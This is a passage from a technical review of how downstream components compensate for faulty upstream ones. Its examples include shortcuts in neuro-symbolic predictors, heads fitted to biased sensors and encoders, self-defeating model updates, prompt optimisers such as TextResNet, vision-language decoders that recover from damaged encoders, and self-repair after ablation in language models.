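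Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared these remedies with their own, which uses prototypes. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a concept's prototype is the average of these lists over a few labelled examples. The closer a new image's list is to a prototype, the higher the probability the network assigns to that concept. This pushes the network to label a 4 as "4" even when another label would give the right sum. The table shows F1 scores on the digits of MNIST-EvenOdd.

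| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Reconstruction | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Entropy regularisation | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| All three | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 96% | 98% | 95% |

The 2023 experiments had similar results. No single remedy worked, but entropy regularisation and concept labels together were enough for Logic Tensor Networks and nearly enough for DeepProbLog. Going by Takemura and colleagues' count of the shortcuts, this may be because the labels rule out the one that uses every digit once, and entropy regularisation discourages the other 34, which leave some digits unused. Even all three remedies together did not work for Semantic Loss, and Marconato and colleagues suspect that its extra neural layer gives it too much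 freedom.

Prototypes also raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a benchmark of coloured shapes. Most of this gain probably came from the labelled images, because ordinary pretraining on altered copies of the same images reached 91%. On MNIST-EvenOdd, such pretraining reached only 55%, so the prototypes mattered there. The method depends on having an example of every concept. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell to 65% with one concept missing and to 42% with two missing.

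On real driving scenes, prototypes helped much less. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images from BDD-OIA, which takes 2,646 separate judgements. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 8% to 16%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs (13 to 15 points). The network did stop reporting the same few combinations so often. (The 2023 paper's 39.4% for the unaided system is so much higher than 8% that the two papers' scores are probably not comparable.)

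Concept labels had a larger effect on BDD-OIA in the 2023 experiments, raising concept F1 from 39.4% to 60.5%, but the action score fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. Entropy regularisation gave the best action score, 72.1%, but a concept F1 of only 48.1%, so a developer who compared only action scores would choose the version with worse concepts. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list concept labels, prototypes and entropy regularisation among the remedies that have failed to prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. They consider reconstruction impractical there because redrawing a pedestrian would require first separating the person from the background.

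### A second task during training

Training a network on two tasks together can also prevent a shortcut. In the 2023 paper, networks trained on sums of a few pairs of digits had a concept F1 of about 0%. Networks trained on products of the same pairs reached between 38% and 78%, and those trained on both reached at least 98%. The method requires correct answers for both tasks, and the tasks must not share a symmetry.

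Such a symmetry is easy to overlook. In the example with the pairs 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, a network that exchanges 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets every sum and product right, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on order. The 2026 overview returns to this example but states that only the correct digits give the right results. Including a third pair, 4 and 2, would settle which digit is which, since 4 is the only digit it shares with the first pair. Asking whether the first digit is larger would also rule out this exchange, but sums and comparisons without products leave other shortcuts. For example, a network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

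### Looking for disagreement between networks

If nobody has labelled the concepts and there is no second task, developers can train several networks on the same answers and compare their concepts. If two networks answer equally well but disagree about which pictures contain pedestrians, at least one of them is wrong. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 networks and rewards them for finding different solutions. On the driving task, the networks should disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights, which they cannot confuse with anything else without getting answers wrong. People can then label only the disputed concepts. According to the overview, this takes fewer labels than relying on a single network's uncertainty, because a network with a shortcut is often confident in its wrong concepts. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, since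 they may all have learned the same shortcut.

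## Prediction heads and prompts fitted to a flawed earlier model

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the downstream rules stay fixed and the upstream network adapts to them. Many other systems do the reverse. Developers freeze a large trained model, so that its weights no longer change, and train a small model called a *fine-tuned head* on its outputs. The large model is often an encoder, which turns a text, picture or recording into a list of numbers called features. For example, a hospital can use one encoder for all its chest X-rays and train a separate head for each disease. A head can learn to compensate for an encoder's consistent faults, just as the model trained on an extractor's subtotals learned to add 20% tax.

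### A head that adds five degrees

Suppose a greenhouse sensor always reads 5 degrees low. Developers fit a linear head, prediction = *a* × reading + *b*, to the sensor's readings and the true temperatures. The best fit is *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. Every prediction is then correct even though every reading is wrong, so the recovery rate is 1.

A technician then installs an accurate sensor. At 20 degrees it reads 20, but the head predicts 25. The predictions will be 5 degrees too high until somebody retrains the head. A repair can mislead people in the same way if they have learned to allow for a model's errors.

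Partial repairs cause a different problem. If a company replaces half of its sensors and retrains one head on all the readings, the head cannot distinguish the old sensors from the new. A head that minimises squared error will add 2.5 degrees to every reading, which leaves every result wrong by 2.5 degrees.

The head can correct the old sensor because a reading that is always 5 degrees low still determines the temperature. If the sensor reported 30 for everything above 30 degrees, no head could distinguish 32 from 38. A head can therefore hide a very large distortion if the distortion is consistent and preserves the information that the task needs.

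Such repairs are hard to coordinate when a model runs as a cloud service, because the people who update the model do not control the software that relies on it. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* warns that updating an image recognition service, for instance, can cause unexpected errors in systems that call it.

### When retraining does not help

Retraining fixes the greenhouse system, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining does not always work. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it makes an upstream model better on its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after developers retrain the downstream model. They assume that developers train the models separately, which is common because a cloud provider may own one of the models, or one model may feed hundreds of others.

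Their analysis splits the final error into three parts. Let *v* be the upstream model and *w* the trained downstream model, and let *L*(*w*, *v*) be the average loss (a measure of error) when *w* works on the output of *v*. Let *L*\* be the lowest loss that any system could achieve on the task. Two ideal downstream models serve as reference points: *w*† is the best possible one for the output of *v*, and *w*ₕ is the best one of the type that the developers have chosen, such as a straight-line classifier. Then

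*L*(*w*, *v*) − *L*\* = [*L*(*w*†, *v*) − *L*\*] + [*L*(*w*ₕ, *v*) − *L*(*w*†, *v*)] + [*L*(*w*, *v*) − *L*(*w*ₕ, *v*)]

The first bracket is the upstream error, which no downstream model could avoid. The second is the approximation error, which comes from choosing too simple a type of downstream model. The third is the estimation error, which arises because training uses limited data and may not find the best model of that type. An update that improves *v* on its own test can increase any of the three.

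Wu and colleagues illustrate the approximation error with an upstream model that assigns each item a position on a plane and a downstream model that separates red items from green ones with a straight line. When the items are in their correct positions, no straight line separates the colours well. The original upstream model misplaces the items in a way that happens to make them easier to separate with a line. The improved model puts them closer to their correct positions, and the downstream model makes more mistakes even after it is retrained. A more flexible classifier could have used the better positions.

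In their example of estimation error, the downstream model can fit quadratic curves, and a good curve exists both before and after the update. But the best curve after the update is more complicated, and the model's six labelled examples are too few to find it.

The upstream error can grow when the update removes information, as the sensor with a limit of 30 degrees does. For example, a model might become better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same features, which leaves little information for a head that distinguishes breeds of dog.

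A system with two upstream models can also get worse because the models no longer complement each other. Here is an invented example with four equally likely cases:

| Case | Correct answer | Model A | Model B, old | Model B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |

Model A and the old model B are each right in only two of the four cases, but a downstream model can get all four right by answering "yes" when they agree and "no" when they differ. The new model B is right in three cases. But cases 1 and 3 now give the downstream model the same inputs, so it can get at most three cases right, even after retraining.

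### Better depth estimates, worse detection

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. An upstream model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the pictures. The system then converts disparity to depth with a fixed formula, depth = constant ÷ disparity, to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. The detectors use this cloud along with the pictures.

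The researchers trained one disparity model to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity. The same disparity error causes a larger depth error for distant objects. If depth in metres is 400 divided by disparity, misreading a disparity of 40 as 39 moves a point from 10 metres to 10.3, but misreading 8 as 7 moves it from 50 metres to 57. The second model had the lower average disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28, so the researchers counted it as the improved one. They then trained two types of detector on the output of each model. The table shows average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and lower when it makes false detections.

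| Detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model | Correct disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on nearby ones | 30.5 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on nearby ones | 44.1 | 46.1 | 62.2 |

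Three of the first four detectors got worse, and one stayed about the same. All four got worse when the researchers scored only the objects' positions as seen from above.

For cars, Wu and colleagues blame the upstream error. The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars are relatively far away. This case depends heavily on the choice of test, since a test of depth error might well have favoured the original model, which the researchers had trained to minimise that error. The drops of about one point are also small, and the reported scores include no measure of variation between training runs.

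The pedestrian result is harder to dismiss because Point-RCNN lost 6.8 points even though the evaluation covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved model was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier images of distant pedestrians in the training data had made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, both did better with the improved model, but Point-RCNN only returned to about its score before the update (34.2 against 34.4).

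The last column uses correct disparities instead of estimated ones, which amounts to an oracle replacement. This raised every score by at least 16 points. A perfect upstream model would therefore have helped greatly, although a slightly better one did not.

### How bad can an encoder be?

An encoder with random weights is an extreme case of a faulty component, because it has learned nothing. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested how well a head could work with such encoders. They combined the pretrained word vectors of each sentence through random, untrained calculations and fitted a simple classifier to the result. They compared this with two trained encoders: InferSent, which had learned from a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train.

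On ten tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points. SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder, although the comparison is not quite fair because SkipThought used older word vectors. The random encoders also relied on trained word vectors, which supplied much of the meaning.

The head succeeds partly because random calculations can scramble a sentence's information without destroying it. Spreading the information over many features also helps a simple classifier separate the classes. Wieting and Kiela used 4,096 features, and using more features usually helped. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) suggests the same may be true of recent models of time series (measurements taken over time), where a trained head appears to benefit when an encoder supplies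 more features.

Tasks that depend on word order revealed more. When the head had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, SkipThought scored 69.4%. A random encoder that ignored word order scored 49.8%, no better than guessing, and two random encoders that processed the words in sequence scored 55.2% and 62.9%. But the trained InferSent scored only 57.3%, so even this test did not cleanly separate trained encoders from random ones.

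### Separating the head's skill from the encoder's

Researchers often train a head, called a probe, to find out what a language model's features contain. A high score may only show that the probe has learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

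They first tested probes on the language model ELMo. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned 71.2% of the random labels. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, so the extra layer had mostly increased the probe's ability to memorise.

They then compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that processed the same word vectors:

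| Probe's score | Untrained network | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear probe | 96.3% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Selectivity of that probe | 20.6 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Grammatical links between words, bilinear probe | 79.9% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The probe identifies parts of speech almost as well from the untrained network as from ELMo's second layer. Selectivity is lower for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words there. The difference between the networks is clearer in the harder task of identifying which word each word depends on grammatically, because recognising the words is not enough.

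Later work found weaknesses in the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for the task is a pure memoriser, so it is quite unlike a natural language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the probes were used on a random model, so this accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, by contrast, the untrained network made the random labels easier to learn, perhaps because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors. Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, presents it as a check on probe accuracy.

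### Recent encoders against random ones

Newer pretrained models do not always clearly beat ones with random weights either. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared seven pretrained models with randomly weighted copies, using the same four types of classifier for both. Pretraining raised accuracy by 2.58 points on average, but the random copy did better in 53 of the 183 comparisons. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested six models of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain. For three of them, random weights were at least as good as pretrained ones at classifying stages of sleep. Pretraining improved five of the six at detecting the brain's response to an event, by 0.032 to 0.065. The smaller of these gains are uncertain, because two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average.

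Sometimes a random encoder is easy to spot. The *EEGDash Corpus* (2026) reports an average score of 0.333 on seven EEG tasks for a pretrained encoder and 0.200 for an untrained one. In *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), a model that performs cognitive tasks on pictures had an accuracy of 0.771 with a pretrained vision encoder and 0.596 with a frozen random one. No single score can therefore serve as a threshold for a sound encoder. A developer has to train the same head on one or, preferably, several copies of the encoder with random weights and see how much worse it does on the same task.

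Training the encoder along with the head can hide even more. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) compared French language models pretrained on different selections of text. When the researchers trained encoder and head together, models with up to 94% less pretraining data did about as well as the one with the full data. With frozen encoders, differences appeared on two tasks, where an extra 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text chosen for variety raised the scores by 11.1 and 6.5 points, while the same amount of randomly chosen text raised them by 1.5 and 2.4.

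Developers can also examine the encoder's features without training a head. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) does this for medical images. For an X-ray that shows a disease, the method finds the five most similar X-rays with the disease and the five most similar without it, searching equally large groups from the same site and camera view. The X-ray is discordant if the encoder places it closer, on average, to the five without the disease. If the features contained no information about the disease, half of the X-rays would be discordant.

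RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, had the lowest discordance rate of the 11 encoders tested on such images, but 18.4% of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung were still discordant. The head's score of 0.826 barely reflected this. The score is the probability that the head ranks a random X-ray with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Across all 11 encoders, the heads missed 30.1% of discordant X-rays and 16.5% of the others. If a discordant X-ray counts as a faulty output, the recovery rate was about 70%. But the researchers had set the heads to catch about 80% of disease, and at that setting the heads also reported disease in about half of the X-rays without it. Some of the recovery therefore came from the heads reporting disease so often.

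The method can also make an encoder look worse than it is. For glaucoma, the typical encoder had a discordance rate of exactly 50%, yet heads on the trained encoders scored between 0.639 and 0.717. The features therefore contained information about glaucoma that comparing whole lists of features did not reveal.

### Prompts that compensate for earlier components

Automatic prompt optimisers can fit a downstream component to an upstream fault without changing any weights. In a chain of language model calls, an optimiser called TextGrad uses a language model to criticise the final answer and pass the criticism back from component to component. Another call then rewrites each component's prompt. If a search step finds the wrong documents, the criticism may be directed at the component that writes the answer, even though the search step caused the mistake.

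Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, studied this in a system that answers questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Its five components rewrite the question, choose search keywords, search Wikipedia, write hints and answer. Four annotators classified the feedback in 50 optimisation runs of TextGrad and of the researchers' own optimiser, TextResNet. The shares are approximate:

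| Feedback | TextGrad | TextResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague to fix the upstream cause | 35% | 5% |
| Tells a faithful downstream component to fix an upstream error | 25% | 7% |
| Blames an upstream component for a downstream error | 15% | 3% |
| Specific and addressed to the right component | 25% | 85% |

The second row describes attempts at learned compensation. A component that has correctly used bad input can satisfy such feedback only by guessing or drawing on prior knowledge, and its new prompt may be wrong for good input. The annotators classified feedback but did not measure how many faults the rewritten prompts hid.

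In one example, the system had to identify which medium-duty truck engine Chevrolet also used in its intermediate and pony cars. The correct answer is the Big Block, but the system answered with a small-block V8. TextGrad's feedback to the answering component was to review which engine family suits heavier-duty uses. By the time the feedback reached the keyword component, it was only a request to improve the search for Chevrolet engine types. TextResNet left the answering component alone because that component's answer matched the hints. Its feedback called for hints that name the exact engine family and a search that includes "Big Block".

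To make such distinctions, TextResNet keeps each component's contribution in a shared record, so earlier information remains available. A language model then checks whether a component followed its instructions and whether its input was sufficient, and divides the criticism into a local and an upstream part. Only the local part can change the component's prompt. If the fault is purely local, a stop signal prevents changes to earlier components. The optimiser also counts the local criticisms (*n*) each component has received since its last rewrite, and chooses the next prompt to rewrite with a probability proportional to exp(*n*/τ). A smaller τ concentrates the rewrites on the most criticised components.

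On HotpotQA, the system scored 33.9 F1 without optimisation, 24.9 with TextGrad and 46.2 with TextResNet. TextGrad's misdirected feedback left the system worse than before, so it evidently did not mask faults successfully. DSPy, a different kind of optimiser, reached 44.9, so TextResNet's lead over the best alternative is small. On three other benchmarks, TextResNet beat TextGrad by 0.4 to 3.4 points.

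Huang and colleagues also added the parts of their method to TextGrad one by one. The shared record raised the HotpotQA score from 24.9 to 32.2, dividing the criticism into two parts raised it to 36.7, and routing those parts separately raised it to 37.7. Choosing which prompt to rewrite based on the prompts' local criticisms added the remaining 8.5 points. Most of the benefit of finding the responsible component therefore seems to come from knowing which prompt to rewrite next, with relatively little from blocking misdirected feedback.

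To test the attribution directly, the researchers shuffled the rewritten questions, so that the later components worked on a question unrelated to the expected answer. TextResNet attributed the fault to the answering component's input in 96% of cases. An unrelated question is easy to recognise, so the rate may be lower for subtler faults, such as a search for the wrong Chevrolet engine.

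## Language models that make up for a damaged image encoder or a deleted layer

A fine-tuned head can correct an encoder's faults only after training on them, but some large language models compensate for damage they were never trained on. Researchers have found this by deliberately damaging systems that join an image encoder to a language model, and also single language models, where later layers make up for a deleted earlier one.

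### Recognising an ear from its surroundings

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, usually has three components. The *image encoder* divides a picture into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The *connector*, a small network, converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words. That language model, called the *language decoder*, uses the converted patches and the question to write the answer.

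Many of these systems use CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP has well-known weaknesses, such as capturing local details less well than whole scenes and being unreliable about quantities. Yet systems built on it do well on tasks that require detail. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the decoder makes up for these weaknesses.

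The researchers chose a task that depends on context, identifying the body parts of animals and people. A patch of brown fur could belong to an ear, a leg or a tail, and often only the surrounding patches show which. The test set has 567 pictures of birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses, sheep and people, with 2,840 outlined part regions.

The models did not write answers in this test. The researchers took each patch's numbers from inside the decoder and applied the decoder's last step, which normally gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. They then looked up the rank of the correct word, such as "ear", and calculated

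score = 1 − log(rank) ÷ log(vocabulary size)

A word ranked first scores 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a word ranked eighth scores 0.80 and one ranked hundredth scores 0.56. Each part region gets the score of its highest-scoring patch.

### Blocking one component, then both

Patches pick up context through attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a model's input. According to *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), this exchange happens only in the attention layers of such decoders. Attention knockout, a method Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023, blocks chosen connections in these layers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

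Takishita and colleagues cut the connections between a part's patches and the rest of the picture, so that the patches of an ear could exchange information only with each other. They did this in the encoder, in the decoder and in both. They printed exact scores only for the intact models and plotted the other results as curves. For LLaVA 13B, the largest model they tested, the results were:

| Context blocked in | Score for object parts |
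|---|---|
| Neither component | From 0.82 (people) to 0.92 (cows) |
| Decoder only | Slightly lower |
| Encoder only | Lower, but much closer to the intact model than to the model with both blocked |
| Both | Far lower, although a few parts, such as people's legs, stayed recognisable |

The model needs context from either the encoder or the decoder, because its score collapses when both are blocked. Blocking only one leaves the other route open, so either test alone would suggest that context in the blocked part hardly matters. Measuring how much the decoder can replace therefore requires the combined block as well. The amount is the difference between the score with only the encoder blocked and the score with both blocked.

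LLaVA's decoder compensates at run time. It was trained with an intact encoder, so it could not have learned to correct this particular damage. It still had access to the neighbouring patches, which kept their own visual details. In the intact LLaVA 13B, scores rise sharply about 20% of the way through the decoder's layers and again at about 40%. The more encoder layers the researchers blocked, the later these rises came, which suggests that the decoder first had to rebuild the missing context.

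The decoder could not rebuild everything. Blocking context in the last six of CLIP's 24 layers made almost no difference to LLaVA 13B but clearly hurt BakLLaVA, which has a smaller decoder. When the researchers extended the block to the last 12 and then the last 18 layers, scores fell towards the level they reached with all 24 blocked. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers extract basic visual features that the decoder cannot replace. However, keeping only those six layers intact barely helped, while keeping the first 18 preserved nearly all of LLaVA 13B's performance. This suggests that much of the context the decoder cannot replace probably arises in layers 7 to 18, perhaps building on the first six.

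The experiment also only partly supports the idea that decoders make up for CLIP's natural weaknesses. With an intact encoder, blocking the decoder's context changed little, so CLIP's features already contained most of what this task required. The weakness may lie in CLIP's text encoder instead. When the researchers used it to identify the parts, CLIP scored far below LLaVA, and they attribute this gap mainly to the text encoder. A developer who tested CLIP as a whole might therefore blame the image encoder for errors caused by the text encoder.

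All the models belong to the LLaVA family or closely follow its design, in which the decoder receives every patch. The pictures are easier than many real ones because each contains only one animal or person of the kind in question, filling at least a fifth of the frame. Most importantly, the scores come from a probing task and do not measure the recovery rate in ordinary use, since a patch that ranks "ear" highly does not guarantee a right answer to a question about the picture.

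### An encoder that got worse in training

Takishita and colleagues damaged their encoders deliberately, whereas Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found a loss that nobody had introduced on purpose. The developers of LLaVA-OneVision 7B took an existing encoder, SigLIP, and trained it further together with the language model. Liu and colleagues compared the original SigLIP, the retrained encoder's output after the connector, and the image information inside the language model. Higher scores are better.

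| Task | Original encoder | Retrained encoder | Inside the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate an object from its background | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Find similar objects across pictures | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Label regions by type of object | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Find the object that a phrase describes | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Match points between two pictures | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
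| Follow an object through a video | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

The retrained encoder was worse on all six tasks. The language model more than made up the loss on the last three, but only part of it on the first three. For instance, it recovered 3.5 of the 8 points lost on labelling regions.

The last column overstates how well the language model does, because the researchers reported the best result from any of its layers and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). Some of the loss may also come from the connector. The language model can also contain the correct information without using it in its answer, which Liu and colleagues found for a third of the questions about artistic style in BLINK, a test of visual perception.

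### Deleting a layer from a language model

The same question arises in a language model that handles only text. Its layers work in sequence, and each adds its output to a running total of numbers. The last step turns this total into *logits*, scores for every possible next word. Besides attention heads, most layers contain an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Researchers often infer what a part contributes by *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising the part. They can set its output to zero, to its average or to its value on an unrelated prompt.

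A part's importance can be measured in two ways. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit, and its total effect is how far the logit falls after the part is ablated. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose input they relied on.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. They tested this on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the word the model ranked highest, also lowered it less after the ablation. For attention layers in the middle of the model,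 the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower the output by only about 0.6.

Researchers now call this *self-repair*. Chinchilla 7B showed it despite being trained without dropout, which had been an earlier explanation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes spare capacity useful. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would also make spare capacity useful, but they call this a conjecture.

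In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a component can shrink the total, and the rescaling then enlarges whatever remains. They also traced part of it to a small number of neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

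*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in a vision model. The researchers compared ablation with random disturbances of equal size and found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

### Why a small drop does not make a part unimportant

Self-repair makes ablation results easy to misread. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of that name to the output. The logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28.

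Removing only the three main heads does little damage because eight backup heads make up for their loss. When the researchers removed both groups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Ablating either group alone had underestimated its importance because the other group was still working. Blocking context in both the encoder and the decoder of LLaVA exposed the same kind of redundancy.

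Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement that tests the intact model one part at a time. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks candidates by how much more the second ablation matters than the first. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model.

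They also removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, which caused similar damage. This did not reveal the backups (the figure fell to about 40%), so the backups are specific to the heads they compensate for. When the researchers removed the main heads and kept the backups' outputs at their original values, the margin fell sharply, so the change in the backups' outputs had been helping to maintain it.

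### Every deletion as a dose

These results suggest that spare parts switch on when a main part fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that the parts that seem to compensate were already working against the main part in the intact model. On this account, ablation removes what they were opposing, so their opposition fades and the output partly recovers.

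They tested this with a simple task in which a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false counterpart that differs only in the fact it asserts. They used instruction-tuned versions of four open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly. In each model they found a *core* of one or two neurons that accounts for 53% to 57% of the model's ability to separate true from false.

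Instead of deleting the core, they turned its signal down gradually. Let *a* be a core neuron's value on a statement and *m* the midpoint between that value and its value on the partner statement. Setting the neuron to any value *v* amounts to a dose

λ = (*v* − *m*) ÷ (*a* − *m*)

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is neutral between true and false, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite statement.

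Ordinary ablation also gives a dose, but the researcher does not choose it. Here are three invented pairs in which someone sets the neuron to zero while the model reads the true statement:

| Value on the true statement | Value on the false statement | Midpoint | Dose when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | −8 |

In the first case, setting the neuron to zero nearly removes the signal. In the third, it pushes the neuron eight times as far from the midpoint as the real false statement would. A study that averages over such cases mixes very different interventions. Replacing the neuron's value with its average is roughly neutral over many pairs, but can be far from neutral for a single pair.

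### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how other parts respond to the dose. They looked at *directions*, fine-grained parts of a model such as single neurons, each of which always pushes the running total the same way, though by varying amounts. A direction's contribution *E* is the amount by which the margin for the correct verdict falls when the researchers replace the direction's value with the one it takes on the partner statement. A positive *E* means that the direction supports the correct verdict, and a negative *E* means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose that

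*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with negative γ is a *counterweight*, which opposes the core's signal, while one with positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the signal on.

For an invented counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the contribution is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 in the intact model. At a dose of 0 it is 0.5, and at −1 it is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The table compares it with an invented backup that stays idle until the core's signal is gone:

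| Dose λ | 1 | ½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Both contributions rise by 3 between the first column and the last, so an experiment comparing only those two doses would find the same amount of self-repair in each. The doses in between distinguish them. The counterweight still opposes the core, so it ends up supporting the correct verdict now that the core signals the wrong one.

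Real neurons behave similarly. One neuron in Qwen's last layers contributes −2.86 on true statements in the intact model and −0.50 at a dose of −1. A straight line through these two values has own = −1.68 and γ = −1.18. The neuron pushes against the correct verdict throughout this range, but it does so less strongly at a dose of −1, and that reduction looks like repair.

### How well the straight line fits

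The researchers tested 81 directions that come after the core. They had chosen these using only the models' weights, looking for directions that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". Sixty-eight had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

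The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new values with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. (*R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) The typical error was 9% of a direction's range. This is good evidence against a sharp switch for most of these directions, but weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, because the new doses lay between the old ones and another smooth curve might have fitted too. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the formula no longer applies.

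Normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The models' fixed weights partly predict how strongly a direction responds. The better a direction's input weights line up with the core's output, the larger the magnitude of γ tends to be (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). This fits the idea that the connection exists before any ablation. But the same alignment predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it isn't a specific test of the formula.

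### Backups or released opposition?

The two explanations make different predictions about partial damage, which matters for hidden faults because real components often weaken without failing completely.

| | Backup that switches on | Opposition that relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| In the intact model | Does little or nothing | Works against the main part |
| After slight damage | May do nothing | Offsets a fixed share of the loss |
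| After complete removal | Takes over some of the work | Stops opposing |

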